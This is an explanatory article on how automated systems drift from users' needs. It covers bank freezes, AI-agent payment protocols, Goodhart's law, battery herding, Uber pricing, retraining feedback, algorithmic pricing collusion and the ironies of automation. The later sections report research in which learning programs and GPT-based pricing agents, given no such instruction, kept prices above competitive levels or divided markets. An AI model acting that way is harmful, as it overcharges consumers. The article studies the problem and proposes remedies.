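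When a bank suspects ordinary fraud, it can often call the customer and ask whether the payment is genuine. But in the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires bank staff to report suspected money laundering to the National Crime Agency. The bank may itself commit an offence if it carries out a payment with suspected criminal money, so it asks the agency for consent and holds the money in the meantime.

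The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it does not reply, the bank may treat this as consent. A refusal starts a further period of 31 days, which a court can extend by several months. During this time, bank staff commit the crime of tipping off if they tell the customer about the report and doing so is likely to harm an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The ban is meant to keep a money launderer from learning about the report and then moving other funds or destroying records. But it also keeps the report from an innocent customer whose wages are in the account. If she knew which deposit looked suspicious, she might be able to clear things up by showing that it came from selling a car. She also can't tell whether the bank is legally barred from explaining or just unwilling to.

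She can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free public body that settles disputes between customers and financial companies. It can examine the bank's evidence in confidence, so her complaint does not depend entirely on what the bank is allowed to tell her. But this takes time, and her rent may be due before the dispute is settled.

Banks do not routinely publish how many of their flags are wrong. Complaint numbers are a poor substitute because many wrongly flagged customers never complain, some guilty ones do, and complaints about a freeze are often more about the delay or the bank's silence than the original flag. The bank itself may not know which flags were wrong, since a report that leads to no prosecution does not prove that the customer was innocent. Banks also have an incentive to be cautious, because missed laundering can bring a large fine, while wrongly freezing a customer's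 account usually costs them much less.

### Ninety days' notice, for some customers

UK regulations made in June 2025 tightened the rules on closing accounts. A payment provider must generally give the customer 90 days' notice instead of two months, and explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. It must also tell customers about any right to complain to the ombudsman (HM Treasury, 2025). The rules cover banks, payment companies and issuers of electronic money (DLA Piper, *Terminating payment services*, 2025).

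The UK's new protections against debanking apply only to open-ended contracts that customers enter into on or after 28 April 2026. Someone who opened an account in 2015 is not protected under that contract, although the bank may choose to treat all its customers alike. Providers can also agree with corporate customers to opt out, according to TLT's *UK strengthen protections against debanking*.

The regulations contain exceptions, and one presumably covers tipping off, because otherwise the law could require a bank both to give its reasons and to conceal them. The right to 90 days' notice of closure also does not help a customer whose account is frozen, because a freeze blocks access to the money without ending the contract. The reform mainly helps customers whom a bank wants to drop for commercial reasons or because it considers them too risky. These customers can now challenge a specific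 explanation.

### When an AI agent does the buying

Most payment systems are built for purchases in which a person clicks a button or taps a card. If an AI agent buys something while its user is asleep, the bank and the shop need another way to check that the user allowed it. Existing systems offer limited support for this, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords.

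Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed digital records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers the items and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Either can be open, containing the user's limits, or closed, applying to one specific purchase.

For example, a user asks an agent to find running shoes for under £100 and signs open mandates with that limit. The agent finds a pair for £85 and creates closed mandates for that pair at that price. It signs them with its own cryptographic key, which the open mandates authorise, as the payments company Eco explains in *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained*. The merchant and the payment provider can then check that the purchase falls within the limits. If the user is present, she can approve the final basket herself.

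The x402 protocol is simpler and mostly suits small purchases by software, such as a single database query. It uses 402, an old web standard code that means "Payment Required". An agent requests a file or service, and the server replies with the code and a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin, a crypto token designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The server checks the payment and delivers. AP2 can use x402 when the user wants to pay in stablecoins.

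By early 2026, agents were making many payments but moving little money. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* counts 109.6 million x402 transactions since May 2025, with an adjusted value of about $15 million, or an average of 14 cents each. The Machine Payments Protocol, a rival system from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, launched in mid-March and handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. Visa contributed to this protocol, but the figure is too small to make it look good.

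The number of genuine purchases is smaller still. Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* reports over 200 million transactions by June 2026, but cites the analytics firm Artemis, which found that more than 95% of the activity was technical signalling that did not involve a buyer and a seller. Some users also trade with themselves to make the network look busy. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* cites an Artemis estimate that this artificial activity averaged 64% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026. Four Pillars' *Where you at, x402?* (2026) reports that the share had fallen from around 90% to somewhere between 20% and 30%.

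Artemis keeps its detailed method secret to prevent evasion, so outsiders cannot check it. Other estimates are inconsistent. Vaughn's *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial* reports $24 million over 30 days and describes about half the activity as fake, but puts real volume near $28,000 a day. That is $840,000 over 30 days, far less than half of $24 million. The safest conclusion is that x402 works technically but its real commercial use is still tiny. AP2 is harder to measure because a card payment made with a mandate leaves no public record.

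### Who pays for the wrong shoes

AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability and liability when an agent makes a bad purchase. It does not settle who bears the loss, which still depends on card rules, contracts and consumer law.

If the agent pays £140 despite the £100 limit, the mandate shows that the agent exceeded its authority, and the user has a good case for a refund. If the user approved the exact basket and later regrets it, she will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy or a legal right to cancel. The hardest case is a pair of shoes that costs £85 and is useless for running. The purchase isn't what the user wanted, but it is within the signed limits, because the mandate includes only the conditions that she or the agent thought to write down.

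PayPal promotes the mandates as "dispute-grade evidence" for merchants. This evidence may make it harder for a consumer to argue that she never agreed to a purchase. In an ordinary dispute, a merchant may struggle to prove what a customer intended, whereas here it has her signature on a broad instruction. The agent's developer might be at fault for misunderstanding her, but to prove that, she would need a record of what she asked for and how the agent turned it into a mandate.

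She can ask her bank to reverse a card payment, but a stablecoin transfer through x402 has no such procedure. Once the transfer is final, she depends on the seller for a refund, and disputing a 14-cent purchase would almost always cost more than the refund.

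## How does a system's goal come apart from its users' needs?

An AI agent that buys useless running shoes within its signed limits has met its goal but not its user's need.

Gaps like this open in grids, transport and markets in four main ways. A proxy can stop tracking what it was meant to measure once a system optimises it. The operator, or someone else who pays, can choose an objective that serves them better than it serves the user. The system can harm people whom the objective leaves out. And machines can each meet their own goal while the system they form fails.

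### When the measure stops working

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, but the idea spread as Goodhart's law, usually in the form that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants:

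- **Regressional:** A score is the true quality plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for large errors. An aggregator that favours the batteries with the best recorded response gets some good batteries and some flattering meters.
- **Extremal:** Optimisation pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed its makers designed it for, so it is a poor guide to damage in the worst storms.
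- **Causal:** Acting on the measure changes what it depends on. If a company builds many turbines on a windy site, they slow the wind that made the site attractive. In the 2010 flash crash, the sell program's own sales helped to raise the trading volume it was following.
- **Adversarial:** Someone with other goals exploits the measure, as the Spanish trading bots allegedly did with order arrival times.

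The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it often does little harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which raising the measure further does not advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how often the measure's error is extreme.

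Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that are related to the goal itself. If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, and the goal varies more than the error, then among cases that score above a very high threshold m, the average value of the goal is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance between them. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, about four-fifths of a very high score reflects the goal and the rest is error. The paper calls this case benign. The score becomes almost useless for ranking the top candidates, but raising the threshold still improves the result.

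The paper also describes a harmful case in which enormous errors are fairly common and the largest ones tend to occur where the goal is low. Suppose a few faulty meters report many times the true discharge, and the fault mostly affects batteries that hardly discharge at all. The more strictly the aggregator selects on the readings, the more broken batteries it selects. In one version of the mathematics, doubling the selection threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter. This proves that optimising a proxy can be worse than ignoring it. Nobody seems to know how many real proxies have errors of this kind, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on that question.

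### Who pays, and who is left out

A better proxy doesn't help if the objective measures the wrong person's benefit. An operator has reason to choose such an objective when its income depends on something other than what users gain, as when an aggregator earns a commission on every trade. The operator can keep using that objective if users cannot see the difference or cannot easily leave.

A program may use up something its objective leaves out if doing so gets it more of what the objective measures. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formal result that leaving some human preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI uses resources optimally. A less extreme version occurs when a company controls electric car charging according to the price of balancing the grid. In the model in *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for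 regions allowing passive balancing* (2025), the company minimises its own imbalance costs, so it takes crowded local power lines into account only if the price reflects them. The paper therefore proposes a price that depends on congestion.

An invented example shows how the two problems combine. An aggregator controls 1,000 home batteries, each with 5 kilowatt-hours in reserve for power cuts. Selling a home's reserve earns €1.25 a day, and the chance of a power cut is 1% a day. In a power cut, the reserve would prevent a loss of €40 in each of 950 homes and €400 in each of the other 50, where somebody uses medical equipment.

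| Per day | Ordinary home | Home with medical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Income from selling the reserve | €1.25 | €1.25 |
| Expected outage loss | 1% × €40 = €0.40 | 1% × €400 = €4.00 |
| Net result per home | +€0.85 | −€2.75 |
| Net result for the group | 950 × €0.85 = +€807.50 | 50 × −€2.75 = −€137.50 |

Selling every reserve therefore nets €670 a day after expected losses, and sparing the 50 medical homes nets €807.50.

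If the aggregator keeps a fifth of the income and passes on the rest, it earns €250 a day by selling everywhere and €237.50 by sparing the 50 homes. Sparing them is best overall but would lose the aggregator €12.50 a day, so a program that maximises its commission sells everywhere. A different commission rate would not change this choice as long as the aggregator is paid only on trades. Better software would not change it either, because it would just find more opportunities to sell.

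The aggregator could also truthfully report that the average household gains €0.42 a day, because each household receives €1.00 and the expected outage loss across the fleet averages €0.58. The median household gains €0.60, and 95% of households gain overall. But each medical home loses an expected €3.00 a day, or about €1,100 a year. These families may not notice for some time, because a given home has a 74% chance of getting through a 30-day month without an outage and seeing only the income.

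Making the aggregator pay for outage losses would protect the medical homes but could go too far. With only €0.25 a day from each home, it would also stop selling from ordinary homes, where the expected loss is €0.40, and a useful service would disappear. It would need to keep at least €0.40 to continue. A rule that excludes the 50 homes avoids this problem, provided that somebody knows which homes they are. (The €400 is itself a crude proxy, since money is a poor measure of what an outage means to someone on a ventilator.)

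### When every part works and the whole fails

Machines that each meet a local goal can fail together if they respond to the same signal without accounting for their own effect on it. Drivers in Braess's paradox do the same when they choose roads, and solar plants did so when they disconnected to protect themselves during the Iberian blackout.

Belgium's balancing market could provide another example. Companies that buy and sell power there must keep to a schedule and settle any deviation at an imbalance price. The grid operator also publishes price signals every minute, so that companies with batteries can help balance the grid by deliberately deviating from their schedules when power is short or plentiful. In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026) used 2023 market data to simulate what would happen as more batteries responded to these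 signals. Each battery discharged at full power when the latest price was above one threshold and charged at full power when it was below another.

Suppose the grid is 100 megawatts short and 300 megawatts of batteries discharge in response to the high price. The shortage becomes a surplus of 200 megawatts, and the operator has to pay for a correction in the other direction. When the price drops, the batteries start to charge, which leaves the grid 400 megawatts short. The simulated batteries had different thresholds and limited charge, so they did not all switch at once, but enough of them did to cause overshoots.

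With 200 megawatts of simulated batteries, balancing costs fell by around 12.5%. Costs rose again as more were added, and from 450 megawatts they were higher than with no simulated batteries, though the owners still made money. Much of the problem didn't show up in the standard figures, because Belgium settles imbalances over 15 minutes and the swings largely cancelled out within that time. Imbalances from minute to minute became clearly worse while the 15-minute averages barely changed.

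The thresholds of 200 and 450 megawatts are rough, because the simulation left out the sharing of reserves between countries and assumed that owners ignore their own effect on the price, while smarter owners might hold back. But the operator evidently considers the problem realistic, since Elia (2025) lists discouraging such oscillations among the aims of its new price formula.

The Netherlands shows signs of the same problem. Spectral, an energy technology vendor, reports that the Dutch grid operator, TenneT, increasingly had to correct the balance in both directions within one settlement period. TenneT lengthened the delay on its published data from two minutes to five, but two-way corrections still rose by 50%, and it reversed the change. New companies were entering the market and TenneT had joined a European platform for reserves, so the traders' reactions may explain only part of the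 increase.

### A stable average at Uber

Binns and colleagues analysed Uber records and found that drivers' mean share of the fare did not change after dynamic pricing, although actual payments did. Only 46% of drivers kept an average share of at least 75%, the level under the old fixed commission. Drivers often received 50% to 60% of a fare, and sometimes less than half. On other trips they received more than the passenger had paid, so Uber lost money on those trips.

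Trips with higher fares also tended to pay drivers less per minute, so a driver who accepted them could end up worse off.

Extra drivers make it easier for passengers to find a car, but Uber does not pay drivers for the time they spend waiting for work. One driver told the researchers that "it doesn't cost Uber anything to have every one of us on the road".

The study could not determine what Uber's program maximises, but its evidence on the split shows why the company's average is a poor guide to how an individual driver is doing.

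### How the gap grows

A system drifts when the gap between its objective and people's needs widens over time. A learned model may drift because it shapes its own training data. If a ride-hailing program predicts many trips in a district and directs drivers there, passengers find cars more easily and take more trips, and the program's next version learns from those trips.

Researchers call this performative prediction, because the prediction can help cause or prevent the outcome it predicts. For example, when an app predicts that a route will be fast and recommends it, drivers may crowd onto the route and slow it down. Engineers usually respond by retraining the model on newer data. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that releasing the retrained model changes the data again, so the model in use may never quite fit the conditions it creates.

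Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses when this process settles down. In the simplest version, each new prediction is

next prediction = s + β × current prediction

where s is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and β is the strength of the feedback. Suppose 100 people a day would take a trip in a district whatever the program predicted, and each predicted trip leads to another half a trip. Starting from 100, the predictions go to 150, 175 and 187.5, and approach 200. If each predicted trip led to 1.2 more, they would go to 220 and 364 and keep growing, at least until the district ran out of passengers.

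Hardt proves that engineers can prevent such runaway growth by adding a penalty, δ, for large predictions. The penalty divides the right-hand side of the equation by 1 + δ, and the predictions settle as long as β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With a penalty of 0.5, the runaway example settles at about 333. If the feedback is equally strong everywhere, retraining preserves the order of the districts, so the busiest district still ranks first even though the numbers are inflated.

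The order of the districts can change if feedback varies between them, a case Hardt's analysis also covers. Without a penalty, predictions settle at s / (1 − β). A district with a stable signal (s) of 100 and feedback (β) of 0.2 settles at 125, while one with a stable signal of 80 and feedback of 0.5 settles at 160. The second district gets more drivers, although without the program's influence fewer people would have travelled there than in the first.

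A stable signal may still be a poor guide to what people need. If residents without smartphones never appear in the trip records, retraining can settle on a figure that leaves them out. Hardt's result guarantees that retraining can settle, but not that it will settle on the right goal.

Fixed formulas can also become less accurate as conditions change, as AEMO's demand forecast did. Similarly, Belgium's formula for provisional imbalance prices does not account for how companies will react to those prices, according to *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024). The paper found that the published prices had become significantly less accurate in recent years. Imbalance prices had also become larger, so companies' reactions may not explain the whole increase in errors.

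Sometimes the problem is a setting that nobody updates. Suppose the aggregator agrees to spare the 50 medical homes and lists them when customers sign up. Over the next few years, people in 20 other homes start to use medical equipment, but nobody adds them to the list. The net benefit falls from €807.50 to €735.50 a day. The program still earns €1,187.50 from its trades, so the loss doesn't show up in the aggregator's accounts. As Waymo's fleet grew, its confirmation rule became outdated in much the same way.

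### Competition, consent and human operators

Competition should correct some of these problems. A rival could offer to leave the medical homes' reserves alone, and those households would be better off switching even if the rival paid them nothing. This works if customers can tell how well a service treats them, have an alternative and can switch without much expense or trouble. It works less well for reserves, because a household may learn what its reserve was worth only after an outage, and for Uber drivers, who can't see how each fare is divided. It doesn't directly help people who are affected but aren't customers, such as residents of a street where a navigation app sends heavy traffic.

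Competition can also discourage investment too late. In the Belgian simulation, profits per megawatt fell as more batteries joined, which would eventually deter new owners. But batteries were still profitable after they had begun to raise the system's costs, so owners could keep adding them well beyond the most useful number.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets serve people because consumers can choose what to buy and companies need human workers, who can strike or go elsewhere. If AI replaces most of that work, people lose bargaining power and also the wages that give them influence as consumers. This suggests that competition protects people only while companies need something from them. The argument is about a possible future economy, though, and most of the systems described here still depend heavily on paying customers.

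One defence of these systems is that users agreed to the terms. This is a good defence when users understood how the terms would affect them, had a reasonable alternative and bore the losses themselves. The South Australian households that accepted occasional export cuts in return for a higher limit come close to this standard. A medical household that knows it is giving up €4.00 of expected protection for €1.00 might also reasonably agree, perhaps because it owns a generator. If it saw only the average gain of €0.42, its agreement is a much weaker defence.

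Uber drivers also accepted dynamic pricing, but one said they did so "because we do not have any other option". Agreement to the original terms is an even weaker defence of drift, because the customer agreed to the service as it was at the time. A household also cannot consent for neighbours who share its power lines.

The strongest of the three replies is that people who run utilities and banks also serve their own interests. Goodhart was writing about human policymakers, and human managers have long used averages to make poor service look acceptable. Uber raised its fixed commission before it introduced dynamic pricing. Conflicts between a company's income and its users' needs are therefore not a reason to return to manual control, especially where people would be slower or make more mistakes.

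The comparison holds when the automated service treats people at least as well as the human one did and they can notice problems as easily. Uber's old commission was the same percentage on every trip, so a driver could check it and organise against an increase. The new split varies from trip to trip, and it took an outside audit to describe the pattern. A human dispatcher at the battery company might or might not have remembered that a customer uses a ventilator. A program with an up-to-date list of such customers would leave her reserve untouched every night, but an aggregator paid only on trades has little reason to maintain that list.

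## Can pricing programs learn to overcharge customers without being told to?

A seller that charges too much normally loses customers to a rival. This protection weakens if sellers' pricing programs learn not to undercut each other. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Learning programs have reached such prices in many simulated markets, and studies of Australian batteries and German petrol stations found signs of weaker competition in real markets. Researchers disagree about why the programs keep prices high, and the reason affects how long high prices would last.

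### Two sellers and a price war

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that each cost $1 to make, and 100 potential customers arrive each round. The figures below use the demand formula from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the study that started most of this research.

| Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.29 each |
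| Both charge $1.93 | $33.75 each |
| One charges $1.93, the other $1.66 | $20.10 and $41.17 |

The competitive price here is $1.47, because when both sellers charge that, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. A company that owned both sellers would charge $1.93, the monopoly price.

If there were only one round, a seller charging $1.93 would gain $7.42 by cutting its price to $1.66. But if its rival responds by dropping to $1.47 in the next round and the first seller has to follow, the first seller earns $11.46 less in that round than if it had kept its price at $1.93. Even a one-round price war therefore costs more than the cut brings in. Two sellers who both expect this can keep their prices high without communicating, as long as they can see each other's prices and care enough about future profits.

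### Learning by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues replaced the sellers with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of machine learning. Each program keeps a table of how much every possible price is worth in every situation. In their main experiment, the program could choose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. This gives 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates one of them:

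new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the program chose and π is the profit it earned. The new situation is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best price available there. The learning rate, α, sets how much one experience changes the entry, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with current profit.

For example, suppose the table's entry for undercutting is $600. The program undercuts and earns $41.17, but the best entry for the new situation is only $560 because the rival is about to lower its price. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new entry for undercutting is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (41.17 + 0.95 × 560), or about $596. The entry falls slightly even though undercutting made a large profit in that round.

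The program usually picks the price with the highest value, but it sometimes picks one at random to gain experience. Random choices become rarer over time, but they still made up about 14% of choices after 500,000 rounds at the setting the researchers examined most closely.

The programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full monopoly pricing would bring. At 85%, each seller in the example would earn about $32 a round instead of $22. The share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

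### Is it really a threat?

Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by letting them settle, then forcing one program to cut its price for one round. The other program lowered its price too, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs set to give little weight to future profits also earned much less extra profit, as one would expect if the threat of a price war was holding prices up. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

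*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. It found similarly high prices and the same response when one program was forced to cut its price. But the other program usually responded with a price drop even when the first was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, which a seller trying to discourage undercutting has no obvious reason to do. In 914 of the pairs, the programs returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, so their return after a price cut is weak evidence that they were enforcing anything.

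The researchers tested a one-round price cut and also calculated the best way to exploit each program, which raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept their prices high because they had never discovered this strategy, even though it would have worked.

How long a high price lasts depends partly on what sustains it. If the pricing programs have missed a more profitable strategy, a seller with better software could find it and bring prices down. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that near-monopoly prices can persist even when neither program's strategy contains an explicit threat and neither seller would gain by switching to another strategy.

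High prices also depend on the programs having learned together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs and switched off learning, the price increase above the competitive level shrank by 80%. In an earlier, similar test, Calvano and colleagues left learning on. Their programs' extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the monopoly gain, but the programs recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Replacing a pricing program might therefore help customers only briefly.

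### Could it happen fast enough?

At one middle setting, the programs in the 2020 study needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. This would take 97 years if they changed prices once an hour, or about eight years at the five-minute pace of Australia's electricity market. Few companies would wait that long while a program experimented with their prices.

Prices begin to rise well before the programs settle, and companies can do some training in simulations. Financial markets could also fit millions of rounds into days or hours. But the results depend on the design of the program and the market. In research that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso review, short-sighted programs reached competitive prices when they could also learn from what other prices would have earned. In the 2020 study, letting a competitor enter and leave at random reduced the extra profit to less than 60% of the monopoly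 gain.

Language models avoid most of the delay because they have already learned from large amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed pricing agents based on GPT-4 in almost the same simulated market, for only 300 rounds per run. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and wrote plans for their next round. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest that they avoid competition.

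The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and noted that lower prices usually increase sales volume. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A shop owner could easily write either version without intending to overcharge anyone.

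Some of the agents' plans included concerns about starting a price war. To test whether this text affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such concerns contribute to high prices, but they probably aren't the whole explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war.

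GPT-4 is an old model, but the researchers report that the main result also holds with GPT-5.2, and when competing companies use different pricing agents. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products also avoided competition by dividing the markets among themselves, without instructions to do so. These were simple simulated markets, and real sellers face new competitors, changing costs and customers who complain.

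### Trading and electricity

In a financial market, overcharging is less obvious. An investor who knows that a share is undervalued profits by buying it, but large purchases push up the price and reveal the information. If several informed investors all buy slowly, they can share a larger profit at the expense of those who trade with them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated this with learning programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. The programs sustained higher profits than competition would allow. Some did so through strategies in which a suspicious price movement triggers more aggressive trading. Others shared a bias in how they learned, so they never learned that trading more would be profitable. This bias resembles what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found among sellers.

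Electricity markets seem especially vulnerable, because a few companies bid against one another every day and automated trading is already common. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four competing generators in 18 versions of a small market. They examined three versions in which tacit collusion seemed most likely. In two, when they forced one generator to bid competitively, the others lowered their own bids, which reduced that generator's profit. In the third, prices were high because crowded power lines limited competition.

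The researchers had picked the most suspicious cases, so two out of three is not an estimate of how often this would happen. Even in those two, removing nearly all memory and foresight from the programs ended the retaliation but did not consistently lower their bids, so part of the high price came from the limits of the grid. The training method also used joint information about the generators, which real competitors would not normally share.

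In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (August 2026), Eschenbaum studied large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market. Their owners often leave bidding to outside software. Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic handle two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known.

Eschenbaum recalculated what would have happened if a battery had offered more of its power at a lower price during the evening peak. In some cases its owner would have earned more, but rival owners who used the same software would have earned less. The batteries' actual bids were consistent with a program that gave the rivals' profits almost as much weight as the owner's. The effect appeared only when one software provider controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity close to setting the price.

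As a check, Eschenbaum compared these groups with 500 matched groups of batteries that used different software, and none explained the bids as well. The main uncertainty is his estimate of the value of keeping power for later. If an owner had a better reason to hold back power than the model allowed for, its bids might look less competitive than they were. He tested for this and found that the hidden costs would have to be implausibly large to explain the results.

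The study estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids stay the same. This problem differs from two separate programs learning to avoid a price war, because here one company's software bids for several competitors. The findings could hold even if nobody designed the software to favour those competitors as a group.

In July 2025, the market began publishing more data on how much energy the batteries held. This helped batteries save power for times of shortage, but it also made bids more alike among batteries using the same software.

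### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how stations' margins, the difference between the price of petrol and its wholesale cost, changed. They had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour. Most occurred around 2017.

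Stations that adopted such software might differ from the others in ways that also affect margins. A struggling station might buy the software and cut its costs in the same month. The researchers therefore predicted which stations would adopt the software from whether their brand's headquarters had decided to adopt it.

Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. If margins had risen because the software predicted demand better, they should have risen at stations without competitors too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted it. An earlier working paper by Assad and the same co-authors, not the published version, reported increases of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% where both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software.

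The researchers may have misidentified some of the stations that adopted the software. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real effect, because they mix users with non-users. The results would be less reliable if a brand's headquarters introduced the software together with another policy that raised margins. But to match the results, that policy would have to leave margins unchanged at stations without competitors, and in small markets until every station had adopted the software, which seems unlikely.

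The study also can't show what the programs had learned. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* describes how automated pricing can raise prices without collusion. If one seller can match any price cut within minutes, its rival gains little from cutting, and both can charge more. This could explain part of the petrol result, but if it did, one fast station alone should have been enough to raise margins. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, said in 2023 that adoption "may have softened competition".

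Despite these objections, the case that programs can learn to overcharge is still strong, because several kinds of software have done so in simulations. It is much less certain that they do so by threatening one another. The petrol and battery studies make it likely that pricing software has weakened competition in some real markets, but two markets are little evidence of how common this is.

### Why customers get little back

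Competition law mostly targets agreements between sellers. A high price is usually legal if each seller chose it independently, even if they all chose the same one. Calvano and colleagues note that their pricing programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action", so a customer would have no emails or records of meetings to show a court.

Some people think "collusion" is the wrong word here. In response to the trading study, Brown (2025) asked in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" The complaint about the word is fair, but the people on the other side of the trades still pay for the result.

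A customer also can't see what the price would otherwise have been. Eschenbaum could estimate it for the batteries only because Australia publishes their bids and the market follows a known formula. A driver at a petrol station sees one price, and a similar price across the street makes it look normal.

Even a customer who knew the competitive price would rarely have enough at stake to sue. If a station's margin rises by 28% from 8 cents a litre, someone who buys 1,000 litres a year pays about €22 too much. The Australian batteries cost each customer even less, because $5.5 million spread over, say, ten million customers is 55 cents a year. Customers could combine such losses in a collective claim, but they would still have to show that somebody broke the law.

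Recent legal changes deal mainly with algorithms that competitors share. The US Justice Department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, a company that recommends rents to landlords, limits its use of competing landlords' private data. New York has banned landlords from using software to coordinate rents. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade and makes such cases easier to bring to court. ITIF (2025), a US think tank, argued in comments to Canada's Competition Bureau that regulators should judge data sharing alone case by case, because it can also help small sellers and reduce search costs. None of these US measures clearly covers two companies whose separate programs learned to keep prices high.

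*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) proposes regulating when and how companies set prices, because competition law can't address harm that arises without collusion. For example, a regulator could limit how often sellers change their prices, so that a seller who undercuts a rival profits for longer before the rival responds. But such a rule could delay price cuts when costs fall.

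Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain pricing programs and test them in a simulated market, which is impossible with human managers. A test that forces only one price cut could mislead investigators, because programs may respond the same way to a price rise. Investigators would also need to check whether a rival could profit from a longer period of lower prices, and whether prices stay high when the program faces a competitor it has not competed against before.

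## Why is it hard for people to take back control?

A petrol station can switch off its pricing software and let the manager set the price again. This is much harder when the software does more work than the remaining staff could. NERL, the British air traffic company whose flight-plan software failed in 2023, can process only a small fraction of its usual flight plans by hand. Airlines build their timetables around the usual number of flights, so even if NERL wanted to stop using the software, it could not switch it off without grounding a large part of British air travel.

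Speed is another obstacle. During the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed before staff could stop the cascade.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why a person who supervises an automated process is often a poor substitute for it. She studied industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left staff to watch the machines and take over when something went wrong.

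Experienced staff can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct back and forth. This skill fades without practice, so people who have watched a reliable machine for years may perform like beginners. They also have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

Operators may also not know enough about the current state of the plant. In manually run plants, staff might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time for this.

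Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might keep refilling a leaking tank, so the level looks normal until the leak is too large to offset.

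Bainbridge suggested that staff control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training, because their staff so rarely have to step in. Companies that automate to cut staff costs are unlikely to want to pay for this training.

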